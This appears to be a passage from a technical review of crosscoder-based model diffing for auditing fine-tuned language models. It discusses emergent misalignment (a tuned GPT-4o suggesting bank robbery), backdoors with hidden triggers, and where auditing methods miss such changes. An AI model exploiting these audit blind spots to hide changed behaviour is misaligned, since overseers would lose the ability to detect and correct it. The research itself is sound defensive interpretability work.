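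The pattern may not extend to unrelated models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared a conventional five-layer network with a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts network fired more often than shared ones, but those exclusive to the conventional network fired less often. However, the researchers trained the two networks separately and set some latents aside as shared, a change meant to reduce the competition.

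Without that change, many latents in the standard crosscoder were classified as shared even though their decoder directions for the two models were almost perpendicular. A single latent can represent two unrelated concepts, one in each model, if they tend to occur on the same tokens. The relative decoder norm compares only the lengths of the two directions, so this latent would count as shared and an auditor would miss both concepts.

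### How much of the chat behaviour is in the error

To measure what a crosscoder fails to capture, Minder and colleagues split the difference between the two models' activations into a part that the dictionary reproduces and a part that it doesn't:

h(chat) − h(base) = (chat reconstruction − base reconstruction) + (chat error − base error)

They then ran the patching test with each part separately. In the toy example, fine-tuning turned (3, 4, 0) into (3, 4, 2). If the crosscoder has learned only the shared latent, it reconstructs both activations as (3, 4, 0). Adding the dictionary's part to the base activation then changes nothing, while adding the error's part produces the fine-tuned activation exactly.

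The dictionary's part gives the figures already reported for the whole dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, 59% over whole responses and 78% over the early tokens. The error's part did slightly better over whole responses but more than twice as badly over the early tokens. So the crosscoders captured how the chat model begins a response much better than how it continues.

The two parts can each close about 60% of the gap because their reductions in KL divergence don't have to add up to 100%. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the output. A patch that moved the output halfway to the chat model's would leave a quarter of the divergence and so close 75% of the gap. Similarly, a patch that closes 59% may have moved the output only 36% of the way. The 59% figure could therefore make the dictionary look more complete than it is.

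The BatchTopK crosscoder can miss this much while explaining about 88% of the variance because the difference between the models can be smaller than the unexplained part. At a cosine similarity of 0.96, the lowest that Chopra measured, the squared length of the difference is only about 8% of the activation's squared length. A crosscoder that left 12% unexplained could in principle reproduce both models well and miss the whole difference between them.

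The experiment doesn't show what the error contains. Some of it may come from concepts without a latent, and some from small inaccuracies in the latents the crosscoder learned. The experiment also can't show much about rare changes, because it averages over ordinary conversations.

### Whether a larger dictionary would help

Adding latents may make room for the rare concepts. The artificial data give some support for this, since the difference in firing frequency disappeared when the dictionary was much larger than the number of features. On Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder with 73,728 latents was 4.5 times as large as the independently trained one with 16,384 but had 12 times as many chat-only latents. However, most of the larger crosscoder's chat-only latents were false, and the smaller one was trained without Gemma's chat template, which many chat-only latents respond to.

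The dictionary might also need to be very large. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the firing frequencies of latents roughly follow a power law, with exponents between −1.0 and −1.2 in the middle of the range and a sharper drop at the rare end. If the power law continued to hold as dictionaries grew, reaching concepts ten times rarer would take seven to ten times as many latents. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, 100 of 73,728 latents are active at a time, so a latent fires on average on one token in 737. The rare concept in the table is about 136 times less frequent than that.

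Extra latents may also go to concepts the dictionary already covers. When *Delta-Crosscoder* increased its redesigned dictionary to about 114,000 latents, more than six times the usual size, the main findings stayed the same, but about six latents now represented a change that one or two had represented before. However, this design reserves most of its latents for differences between the models, so the result doesn't show what a standard crosscoder would do with more latents.

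Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, varied the size of standard crosscoders directly. They compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. The tuned model chose a correct tool on 19% of test prompts. They then replaced its activations with a crosscoder's reconstruction and tested it again. Averaging their 12 standard crosscoders by setting gives these results:

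| Setting | Average rise in correct tool choice |
|---|---|
| 8,192 latents | 36 points |
| 16,384 latents | 30 points |
| 45 active latents | 40 points |
| 90 active latents | 29 points |
| 160 active latents | 31 points |

Neither a larger dictionary nor more active latents increased the gain. A perfect reconstruction would have left the score at 19%, so the gains come from reconstruction errors that happened to favour tool calls. A bigger gain therefore doesn't mean a more faithful dictionary. Across all 48 crosscoders in the study, including a redesigned type, the gain had almost no correlation with reconstruction error (0.08).

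Shportko and colleagues also passed the base model's activations through the standard crosscoders, which raised the model's rate of correct tool choices from 0% to an average of 8.9%. They suggest that shared latents had absorbed some of what reinforcement learning changed. If so, the dictionary contained part of the difference, but in latents labelled as shared, which an auditor would probably ignore.

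Dictionary size can't be the only constraint on the crosscoder. Dumas and colleagues report that a sparse autoencoder trained on the difference between the base and fine-tuned Gemma models' activations closed 82% of the KL gap with 2,304 latents. The crosscoder had 32 times as many latents, with the same number active per token.

### Whether more active latents would help

Allowing more latents to be active should help with small changes, since a latent would not have to rank as high to be active. *Delta-Crosscoder* tested this with standard BatchTopK crosscoders on ten model organisms. A crosscoder counted as successful if its latents passed checks that involved steering with them and reading the texts that activated them most strongly. The crosscoders succeeded on four or five of the ten organisms with 200 active latents (the paper gives both figures) and on four with 400.

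The additional active latents did improve reconstruction, raising explained variance for all eight organisms with published figures. For a Llama model trained to believe false baking advice, it rose from 69.5% to 77.7%, but neither crosscoder found the change. The share of dead latents, those that never fired in 10 million tokens, also rose in five of the eight cases. For a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats, it went from 8% to 58%, and the crosscoder with 400 active latents missed a change that the other had found. These results come from a small number of training runs, in a paper that proposes a rival design, but they contain no sign that a higher limit solves the problem.

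More than half of the baking model's 10,240 latents were dead at either setting, so a shortage of latents can't fully explain why the crosscoders missed the false belief. Part of the reason may be that rare concepts are harder to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that the average training signal for a latent's direction is proportional to how often its concept occurs. For the same error, a concept that occurs on one token in 100,000 gives a thousandth of the signal of one that occurs on one token in 100. Common training algorithms can offset some of this difference by rescaling their updates, but 100 million tokens would still contain only about 1,000 examples of the rare concept, compared with a million of the common one.

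More training data would supply more examples of a concept only if the concept occurs in that data. If a backdoor's trigger never appears there and nothing else activates the same direction, using a latent for that direction would not reduce the training loss, however many latents the dictionary has.

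## Concepts both models have but use differently

Fine-tuning can leave a concept in place and change only the inputs that activate it. A crosscoder can't represent this directly, because it learns two directions for each latent, one for each model, but computes only one strength, which it applies to both. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* describes a BatchTopK version that averages the values it computes from the two models before deciding which latents to keep.

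### One strength for two models

Both models could represent a refusal concept along the same direction, of length 1, but activate it on different text. For example, the base model could activate it on legal disclaimers, such as "this does not constitute legal advice", and the fine-tuned model on harmful requests instead. Both would still activate it on text where somebody declines to help.

| Input | Base model | Fine-tuned model | One shared latent | Base-only latent | Chat-only latent |
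|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal disclaimer | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Harmful request | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Written refusal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If a disclaimer activates the refusal concept at strength 5 in one model and 0 in the other, a crosscoder with a single refusal latent reconstructs it at the average, 2.5, in both. The latent's decoder directions for the two models have the same length, so it counts as shared. A researcher who reads the texts that activate it will find disclaimers, harmful requests and refusals, but can't tell which model responds to which. Since the latent adds the same vector to both reconstructions, the entire difference between the models ends up in the reconstruction error.

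The crosscoder reproduces both models exactly using two latents, one exclusive to each model, but this latent decoupling makes it look as if fine-tuning deleted one refusal concept and created another.

A dictionary with few latents to spare would tend to keep the single blurred latent instead of splitting it in two. If each kind of input makes up a fraction p of the tokens, and we ignore the penalty, the single latent removes 75p of squared error and splitting it removes only another 25p. Using the extra latent for an ordinary shared concept of strength 5 and frequency p would remove 50p. BatchTopK creates an incentive to add a shared latent for written refusals, but the other two kinds of input would still need exclusive latents to be reconstructed accurately.

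### Equal numbers of exclusive latents

A split like this produces one exclusive latent in each model, which may be why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found near-equal numbers of exclusive latents in the Anthropic models they compared. The exclusive latents they could interpret were also similar in both models. When they compared a base model with an assistant, for example, both had exclusive latents for chatbot behaviour.

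One possible cause was that the crosscoder's training data contained too many chat transcripts. Removing them lowered the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two counts stayed about as close as before.

When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues chose which features in artificial data were shared and which were exclusive, the counts followed the true proportions, so the method doesn't balance them automatically. The counts balanced only in the data described earlier, where some features were rarely active in both models at once. The researchers suggest that a base model may represent an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model's version of this feature also depends on the prompt that led to the refusal.

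They call this a crude mock-up and think it at least partly explains the balance. Since the counts on Gemma 2 2B were unequal, they also suspect that something specific to their own models or training contributed.

### Shared latents that point in different directions

A latent's base and chat decoder directions can also have equal length but point different ways. If they are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), both have length 1 and the relative decoder norm is 0.5, but their cosine similarity is only 0.36. Later layers that read the second coordinate will receive much less of the concept in the chat model.

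In Anthropic's comparison of a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, the cosine similarity of shared latents peaked near 1 but extended to negative values. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret the low values as "same features, used differently". Their artificial data supports this interpretation, since rotating the shared features further between the two models lowered the similarities. In the real models, the low-similarity latents often responded to a specific context or a single token.

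Some low-similarity latents may instead combine two unrelated concepts, as may have happened when Chaudhari and colleagues compared separately trained models. A base model and its fine-tuned version should have fewer of these accidental pairs than those models.

An auditor can calculate the cosine similarity of every shared latent at almost no cost. But neither this nor the relative decoder norm would reveal the blurred refusal latent:

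| What fine-tuning did to the concept | Relative decoder norm | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Raised its strength from 5 to 8 on the same inputs | 0.69 | 1 |
| Moved it to another direction | 0.5 | Below 1 |
| Moved it to other inputs, with one latent for both models | 0.5 | 1 |

Both measures compare the latent's decoder vectors for the two models, and these are the same for the refusal concept. To detect a change in how the models use the concept, the auditor needs to measure how strongly it activates in each model separately.

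### The tied crosscoder

The tied crosscoder, which its author presents as a research update and not a finished paper, provides this separation. It replaces each latent with a group of three strengths that use the same pair of directions. For group i, s is the shared strength, b the base strength and c the chat strength:

contribution to base reconstruction = (sᵢ + bᵢ)dᵢ(base)

contribution to chat reconstruction = (sᵢ + cᵢ)dᵢ(chat)

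In the refusal example, one group can reproduce both models exactly. It uses b = 5 on disclaimers, c = 5 on harmful requests and s = 5 on written refusals. A researcher can then see that both models have the concept and where each one uses it.

With an ordinary L1 penalty, training would have no reason to use the shared strength when both models activate the concept, since b = c = 5 would cost the same as s = 5. The author therefore multiplied the penalty on b and c by a factor η greater than 1:

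λ Σ [sᵢ(‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖) + η(bᵢ‖dᵢ(base)‖ + cᵢ‖dᵢ(chat)‖)]

The author trained a tied crosscoder with 16,384 groups and η = 2 on layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. For each group, the author divided the number of times the chat strength was active by the number of times the shared strength was, to measure how much of the concept's use was specific to the chat model. Most of the groups with the highest ratios were clearly related to chat, for example to detecting instructions or refusing to answer.

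One group closely matched the refusal example. Its chat strength was highest on refusals by an assistant, and its base strength was highest on legal and medical disclaimers. The author concludes that chat training combined several kinds of refusal that the base model already had. However, the author took the top chat examples from conversations and the top base examples from general text, so some of the contrast may come from the texts rather than the models.

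The loss also favors splitting the concept into two groups whenever the tied crosscoder has a spare group, which weakens the tie the loss is meant to create. At η = 2, the penalty for the refusal group is 10λ on each of the three inputs, or 30λ in total. Two separate groups could reproduce the same activations with a total penalty of 20λ if one had a chat direction of zero length, the other had a base direction of zero length, and both used only their shared strengths.

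The same loophole applies to a concept that exists only in the chat model. Using the shared strength with a base direction of zero length is penalized half as much as using the chat strength, so a new concept could get a chat-to-shared ratio of zero. This may be why the author found no group whose chat strength was active more often than its shared strength. The author tried no other value of η but expected a smaller one to work better.

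### Testing whether exclusive latents are copies

The same author ran three smaller experiments to test whether changing how a model uses a concept produces latents that wrongly appear exclusive to one model. The first experiment fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B twice on 2,000 passages that originally continued with "blue" or "green". One version learned the correct colours, while the other learned the wrong colour in half of the passages, which made the two concepts occur together more often. A standard crosscoder trained on these two models learned a supposedly exclusive latent for each. Both latents promoted the words "blue" and "green", and their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97.

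When the author compared the half-swapped model with the original Gemma, the crosscoder again learned a blue-green latent exclusive to the half-swapped model. This time, its closest counterpart was a shared latent, with a cosine similarity of 0.91. An auditor who searched only for matching pairs of exclusive latents would have missed this pair. The author had not yet tested whether a tied crosscoder would group the two latents together.

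The second experiment looked for a similar change in ordinary chat training, using Gemma 2 9B. For each model, the author used a separate sparse autoencoder to make two lists of latents. The first contained latents more active on prompts likely to lead to "I cannot" than on prompts likely to lead to "Yes", and the second contained latents more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The overlap between the lists (the number of latents on both divided by the number on at least one) was about 0.19 for the base model and 0.39 for the chat model.

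This is what we'd expect if chat training had linked harmfulness to refusal. But the two autoencoders may divide concepts differently, and the experiment had no baseline for chance. Two lists, each containing a random half of all the latents, would have an overlap of 0.33. The author also acknowledges that something else may explain the difference.

In the third experiment, the author searched a standard crosscoder for the closest counterpart of each exclusive latent in the other model. The exclusive latents had closer counterparts than the shared latents did, so the author called them "less exclusive than the shared latents". This makes sense because the search for a shared latent's counterpart left out that latent's own direction in the other model. One shared latent can represent a concept in both models without a second copy, but a split concept has a separate latent for each model, which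 the search can find. The result therefore supports splitting, and an auditor can run the same search on any crosscoder before treating an exclusive latent as new.

### Universal sparse autoencoders

Universal sparse autoencoders also calculate a separate set of strengths for each model, but their training encourages these strengths to agree. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, developed the method to find concepts shared by unrelated image models. At each training step, they choose one model i at random, encode its activations into latent strengths z⁽ⁱ⁾, and use those strengths to reconstruct the activations of every model j:

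loss = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − z⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ʲ⁾‖

Here A⁽ʲ⁾ contains model j's activations for a batch of inputs, and D⁽ʲ⁾ contains its directions.

In the refusal example, if training chooses the base model on a harmful request, the refusal strength is 0, so the strengths can't directly supply the chat model's refusal. If training chooses the chat model instead, its refusal strength of 5 adds a refusal to the base reconstruction, which should have none. Either way, the loss penalises the difference that an auditor wants to find.

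The encoder could avoid this error by learning to activate a latent whenever the base model represents a request as harmful. The chat model's direction for that latent could then include refusal. The crosscoder would reconstruct both models' activations well, but the latent would be active in both models, and the new link between harmfulness and refusal would be hidden in the latent's chat direction. A trained stitching map can hide a change in the same way.

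If one model's activations can't predict a concept in the other, the objective favours shared concepts even more than a crosscoder does. With two models and squared-error loss, a shared concept of size s and frequency p removes 2ps² of error at every step. An exclusive concept of the same size and frequency removes ps², but only at steps that use the model that has it, so it removes ps²/2 on average. The shared concept therefore removes 4 times as much error as the exclusive one, compared with twice as much in a crosscoder. With three models, it removes 9 times as much.

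Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge this selection pressure. They trained a dictionary of 6,144 latents on three image models, and only 23% to 38% of the dictionary's concepts, depending on the model, had a close match in a sparse autoencoder trained on that model alone. The dictionary still contained some concepts exclusive to one model, such as DinoV2's latents for perspective lines and tilted views.

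The results also show that counting how often each model uses a concept can miss large differences in use. More than 1,000 latents fired about equally often in all three models. But when Thasarathan and colleagues checked whether the models used a latent on the same part of the same image, all three did so in only 27% to 34% of cases on average, depending on the model.

Researchers who want one dictionary for many models treat such disagreement as a defect. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that the method aligns only the numbering of the latents, while each model keeps its own version of the concept. In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) force all models to select the same latents but let each model activate them at its own strengths. On a measure of how well concepts matched across models, SPARC scored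 0.80 and the universal autoencoder scored 0.22.

On a harmful request, SPARC could in principle give the refusal concept a strength of 0 in the base model and 5 in the chat model. However, it is also trained to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's strengths, which penalises unequal strengths. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) points out that selecting latents jointly makes the models use the same ones by construction. During half of training, it lets a single model choose the latents for all of them, so that each model can later be analysed on its own.

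Ognev and colleagues trained their dictionary on four language models with about a billion parameters each, including the Llama 3.2 1B base model. They then froze it and attached the Llama chat model by training only a new encoder and decoder. The frozen dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations as well as a dictionary trained for that model. This suggests most of what the chat model represents was already in the frozen dictionary, although a rare or small addition would hardly affect the reconstruction score. The new encoder and decoder may also absorb some of what changed, because they can adapt to the chat model.

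### Persona latents in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment shows why changes in how a model uses an existing concept matter for safety. A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can start to behave badly on unrelated questions. When OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o to give incorrect advice on car maintenance and then asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

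To find the cause, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* applied one fixed sparse autoencoder to GPT-4o before and after this fine-tuning. The researchers ran both models on 44 prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. They tested the top 1,000 by steering and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The most effective was a "toxic persona" latent, which fires in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others represented sarcasm.

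Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The change in the latent's strength also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The latent's strength rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

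A search limited to exclusive latents would probably miss this persona. Because the autoencoder came from the base model, the latent represents something GPT-4o had learned before the harmful fine-tuning. If its direction stayed the same, a crosscoder would classify it as shared. If its strength on a prompt rose from 1 to 6, the crosscoder might average the two and give 3.5. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, such a latent would be one of 53,569 shared latents, and an auditor would have no particular reason to read it.

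The crosscoder might instead learn a separate chat-only latent for the additional activity. The auditor would then find the persona but might wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning data had created it. As a result, the developer could filter only that data, although removing the persona altogether may also require filtering the pretraining data.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open-weight models. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes caused by the subject matter would largely cancel out. Latents for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm and manipulation became more active, while those for refusal and the assistant's identity became less active. Steering with one latent in Gemma 3 27B made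 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

Most of the 200 latents whose strength rose the most had no apparent connection to alignment, and the size of the rise didn't predict the effect of steering. Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 candidates per model by reading the latents' descriptions, and 20% of these produced misalignment. Chopra measured a divergence in latent strengths with dictionaries of 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 latents, so an auditor should expect a long list of changed latents at any dictionary size.

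Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested more directly whether fine-tuning relies on a persona that is already there. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical answers twice, attributing them once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one. He derived a small set of persona directions from the differences in activations, before any harmful fine-tuning. When he removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

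This is strong evidence that the persona directions existed before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning used them. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't isolate what makes the behaviour spread. Nadaf also studied only one model, which already had chat training, so the persona may not come from pretraining.

OpenAI's researchers knew which behaviour they were looking for and had prompts that produced it. To see whether an auditor could manage without those prompts, they ranked the latents again using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. They didn't test whether an auditor could then pick out the harmful latents without knowing the behaviour. They expected a fixed autoencoder to work because the fine-tuning was brief, and suggested crosscoders for longer training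 that changes the representations more. But they found the persona latents by measuring how strongly each latent activated in each model, and a standard crosscoder doesn't measure this separately for the two models.

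## Crosscoders redesigned to keep the differences

A standard crosscoder tends to learn shared latents because each one reduces reconstruction error for both models. Researchers have tried to preserve differences between the models by setting aside latents for shared concepts with a lower sparsity penalty, by reserving latents for each model, and by adding a loss term based on the difference between the two models' activations.

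### Designated shared features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed the smallest change. They set aside a group of latents, S, that must write the same direction to both models, and penalise these latents less than the rest:

‖base error‖² + ‖chat error‖² + λₛ Σ (i in S) zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ + λ Σ (i not in S) zᵢ(‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖)

They set λₛ to between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ and put 10,000 of about 250,000 latents in S. The penalty on a latent in S falls by more than this ratio suggests, because its length counts once instead of twice. At strength 5 and length 1, an ordinary shared latent adds 10λ to the loss, while a latent in S adds between 0.5λ and λ.

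Lowering the sparsity penalty on designated shared latents is meant to help the exclusive ones. The designated latents should fire often and absorb much of what the models have in common, leaving less shared error for the other latents to reduce. Because a designated latent uses the same vector for both models, it also can't absorb a change in a concept's size. If a concept has length 3 in the base model and 5 in the chat model, the best single vector has a length of about 4. It misses each activation by about 1, and the difference of 2 has to go to another latent or stay in the error.

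When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small base model with its helpful version, the exclusive latents fired less often than before, and most had one clear meaning, usually tool use or chatbot behaviour. The design also produced readable latents for a backdoored model. But the lower firing rate is weak evidence, because they chose the penalty ratio for making exclusive latents fire about as often as shared ones. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, so the design didn't remove whatever causes that balance. Among the 240,000 ordinary latents, representing a shared concept still reduces error twice as much as representing an exclusive one.

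The ratio may also need adjusting for each pair of models. When Chaudhari and colleagues used 0.1 to 0.2 on separately trained networks, the crosscoder reconstructed them poorly, and they needed about 0.7. They suspect that the lower values suit only a model and its fine-tuned version. Even at 0.7, some latents outside the designated group that counted as shared pointed in opposite directions in the two networks.

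*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* uses a crosscoder to compare three chat models with versions trained further on preference data, which marks some answers as better than others. The crosscoder forces 6% of its latents to be shared. The paper reports that one training method, DPO, mostly rotated shared concepts, while another, ORPO, weakened them. Nobody knew the true changes in advance, so these results can't show how many differences the crosscoder missed. The largest failure was visible without a crosscoder, because ORPO cut the Llama model's score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10.

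### Dedicated feature crosscoders

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the whole dictionary before training starts. Some latents belong only to model A, some only to model B, and the rest are shared:

A reconstruction = Σ (shared) zᵢdᵢ(A) + Σ (A only) zᵢdᵢ(A)

B reconstruction = Σ (shared) zᵢdᵢ(B) + Σ (B only) zᵢdᵢ(B)

loss = ‖A error‖² + ‖B error‖² + a small term that revives unused latents

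An A-only latent is computed from model A's activations and used to reconstruct them, with its direction in model B fixed at zero. Model B's reconstruction error therefore doesn't affect it, and shared concepts can't take its place in the dictionary.

In a standard crosscoder, the relative decoder norm imperfectly measures whether a latent is exclusive to one model. Here the researcher decides how many latents will be exclusive, and training uses them whether or not the models differ that much. A concept that both models have can be split between one A-only latent and one B-only latent and still be reconstructed perfectly. The limit on active latents discourages such pairs but doesn't prevent them.

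Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. Each concept was a random direction in a space of 256 dimensions. They distorted model B's directions with a random linear map and a shift to imitate a different architecture. They counted a latent as recovering a concept if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

The dedicated version recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, which was adapted to BatchTopK by letting the designated latents be active more often. Its lead was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably the case for real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest in the dedicated version. This supports the explanation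 that competition from shared concepts makes exclusive ones harder to learn.

The dedicated version also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts placed in an exclusive partition, and others were latents that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because a missed difference is worse for an auditor than a false one. That is reasonable as long as the list of flagged differences stays short enough to check.

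### The comparison of Llama and Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on real models by comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B. The two models come from different companies and neither is a fine-tuned version of the other, so the results are only indirect evidence of how the design would handle fine-tuning.

Since nobody knows which concepts really are exclusive to Llama or Qwen, they devised an exclusivity score based on stitching:

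1. They trained a linear map, with a shift, from each model's activations to the other's, separately from the crosscoder.
2. They used the map to convert a latent's direction in one model into a direction for the other.
3. They steered each model with its own version of the direction, at several strengths.
4. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the score was 6 minus that rating.

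A score of 5 means that the latent's effect didn't carry over to the other model. The test compared a random sample of latents from the dedicated partitions with the 500 latents per model with the most extreme relative norms in a standard crosscoder. The dedicated latents scored 5 more often, while many of the standard ones scored 1. The shared latents of the two crosscoders had almost the same scores. This is a good result for the dedicated design because its latents were sampled at random, while the standard crosscoder's were its top-ranked ones.

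But a high score can also mean that the map failed. One latent with the maximum score makes Llama talk about floating islands. When the researchers steered Qwen with the converted direction, it repeatedly wrote "the user is the user", which is better evidence that the conversion failed than that Qwen lacks a concept of floating islands. Other latents with the maximum score represent hiking trails in Llama, and leap years and the Django web framework in Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that a model represents such a concept along a direction with no linear counterpart in the other model, not that the other model lacks the concept.

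The dedicated crosscoder found a Qwen latent that controls agreement with the Chinese government's positions and a Llama latent that controls claims of American superiority. Strengthening the Qwen latent made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made the answers more truthful. The standard crosscoder found only a broad version of the Qwen latent, which ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so an auditor who started with the most extreme latents would probably never have reached it.

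The researchers expected to find political latents like these. When they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they also found a latent they hadn't known about, which controls GPT-OSS's refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This is the best evidence that the method can reveal a difference nobody thought to test for.

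Finding such latents took a lot of sorting. Each exclusive partition in the Llama–Qwen crosscoder had 6,553 latents, and about 9,300 of the latents in the two partitions were active and interpretable. Claude flagged 602 of these as potentially important, and five of those led to the clear political differences that the researchers present as their main results. Most of the flagged latents concerned violence, sexual content, hacking and other safety topics, often with near-duplicates in the two partitions, although both models refuse such requests in similar ways. Anthropic, which supported the work, warns that the method is "not a silver bullet" and that one comparison can produce thousands of unique features.

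The results also varied between training runs. With 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model, three runs from different random seeds gave:

| Latent | Runs that found it |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the Chinese government | 3 of 3 |
| American superiority | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's political status | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan's political status | 2 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | 1 of 3 |

An auditor who trains one crosscoder should therefore expect to miss some differences that another run would have found.

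In preliminary experiments comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran into "mirror features", the matching pairs of exclusive latents that other researchers had seen in standard crosscoders. The design makes such pairs easy to form. In the earlier refusal example, the crosscoder could put one refusal latent in each exclusive partition, and the changed concept would again look like one concept deleted and another created.

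### A loss on the difference

*Delta-Crosscoder*, by Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, is built for narrow fine-tuning. It adds a term that asks the dictionary to reproduce the difference between the two activations:

Δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(base)

delta loss = ‖Δ − Σ (non-shared) zᵢ(dᵢ(fine-tuned) − dᵢ(base))‖²

total loss = reconstruction loss + sparsity term + 0.005 × delta loss

The sum leaves out the shared latents, which make up 20% of the dictionary, so only the other 80% can reduce the delta loss. Leaving them out matters only if a shared latent's two directions can differ, since identical directions would cancel anyway. But if they can differ, the ordinary reconstruction loss can still train a shared latent to represent a change between the models.

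The extra term helps because an unlearned concept adds to the delta loss only if the models differ on it. Take a concept of size 2 on an input where it occurs:

| Concept left out of the dictionary | Reconstruction loss | Delta loss | Total with weight 0.005 | Total with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the fine-tuned model only | 4 | 4 | 4.02 | 8 |
| In both models, unchanged | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

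The delta loss would need a weight of 1 to cancel the advantage of shared concepts exactly. At the published weight of 0.005, it would raise the value of an exclusive concept by only 0.5%. This comparison assumes that the two losses are on the same scale, which may not hold in the actual code, because Kassem and colleagues found that larger weights dominated training and harmed reconstruction. Still, it raises the possibility that most of the design's effect comes from its other parts.

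One of these parts is a separate limit on active latents for each group. In a standard BatchTopK crosscoder, latents for shared concepts can displace a latent for a frequent but small change. With separate limits, that latent competes only with other non-shared latents. The shared group's limit is twice as high even though the group has a quarter as many latents, so a shared latent is active about eight times as often on average. As in the design from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, a few frequently active latents represent what the models have in common.

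The other part is contrastive text. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 random prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and then ran both models on every prompt and answer. This makes rare changes more frequent in the training data. The contrastive text supplied about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens, and roughly half of it came from the fine-tuned model. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in 100,000 of ordinary text but on one in 100 of the fine-tuned model's answers. Adding the contrastive text would raise its frequency to about one token in 2,000, or 50 times as often, and the benefit of representing it would rise by the same factor.

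Contrastive text can't do this for a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the prompts, because the fine-tuned model would answer normally. None of the ten model organisms in the study had such a trigger.

### Ten model organisms

Kassem and colleagues tested four methods on ten fine-tuned models with known changes. Six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports. Two Llama models had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and the other about Kansas voters accepting an abortion ban that they actually rejected. A Gemma model had learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it, and a Qwen model had picked up a preference for cats from number sequences, an effect known as subliminal learning.

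For each organism, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms, steered with them and read the texts that activated them most. A method succeeded if it produced at least one latent that passed these checks:

| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
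| Emergent misalignment, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word, Gemma (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats, Qwen (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kansas vote, Llama (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cake baking, Llama (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The total for BatchTopK with 200 active latents comes from the organisms the paper lists by name. Elsewhere, the paper gives it as four.

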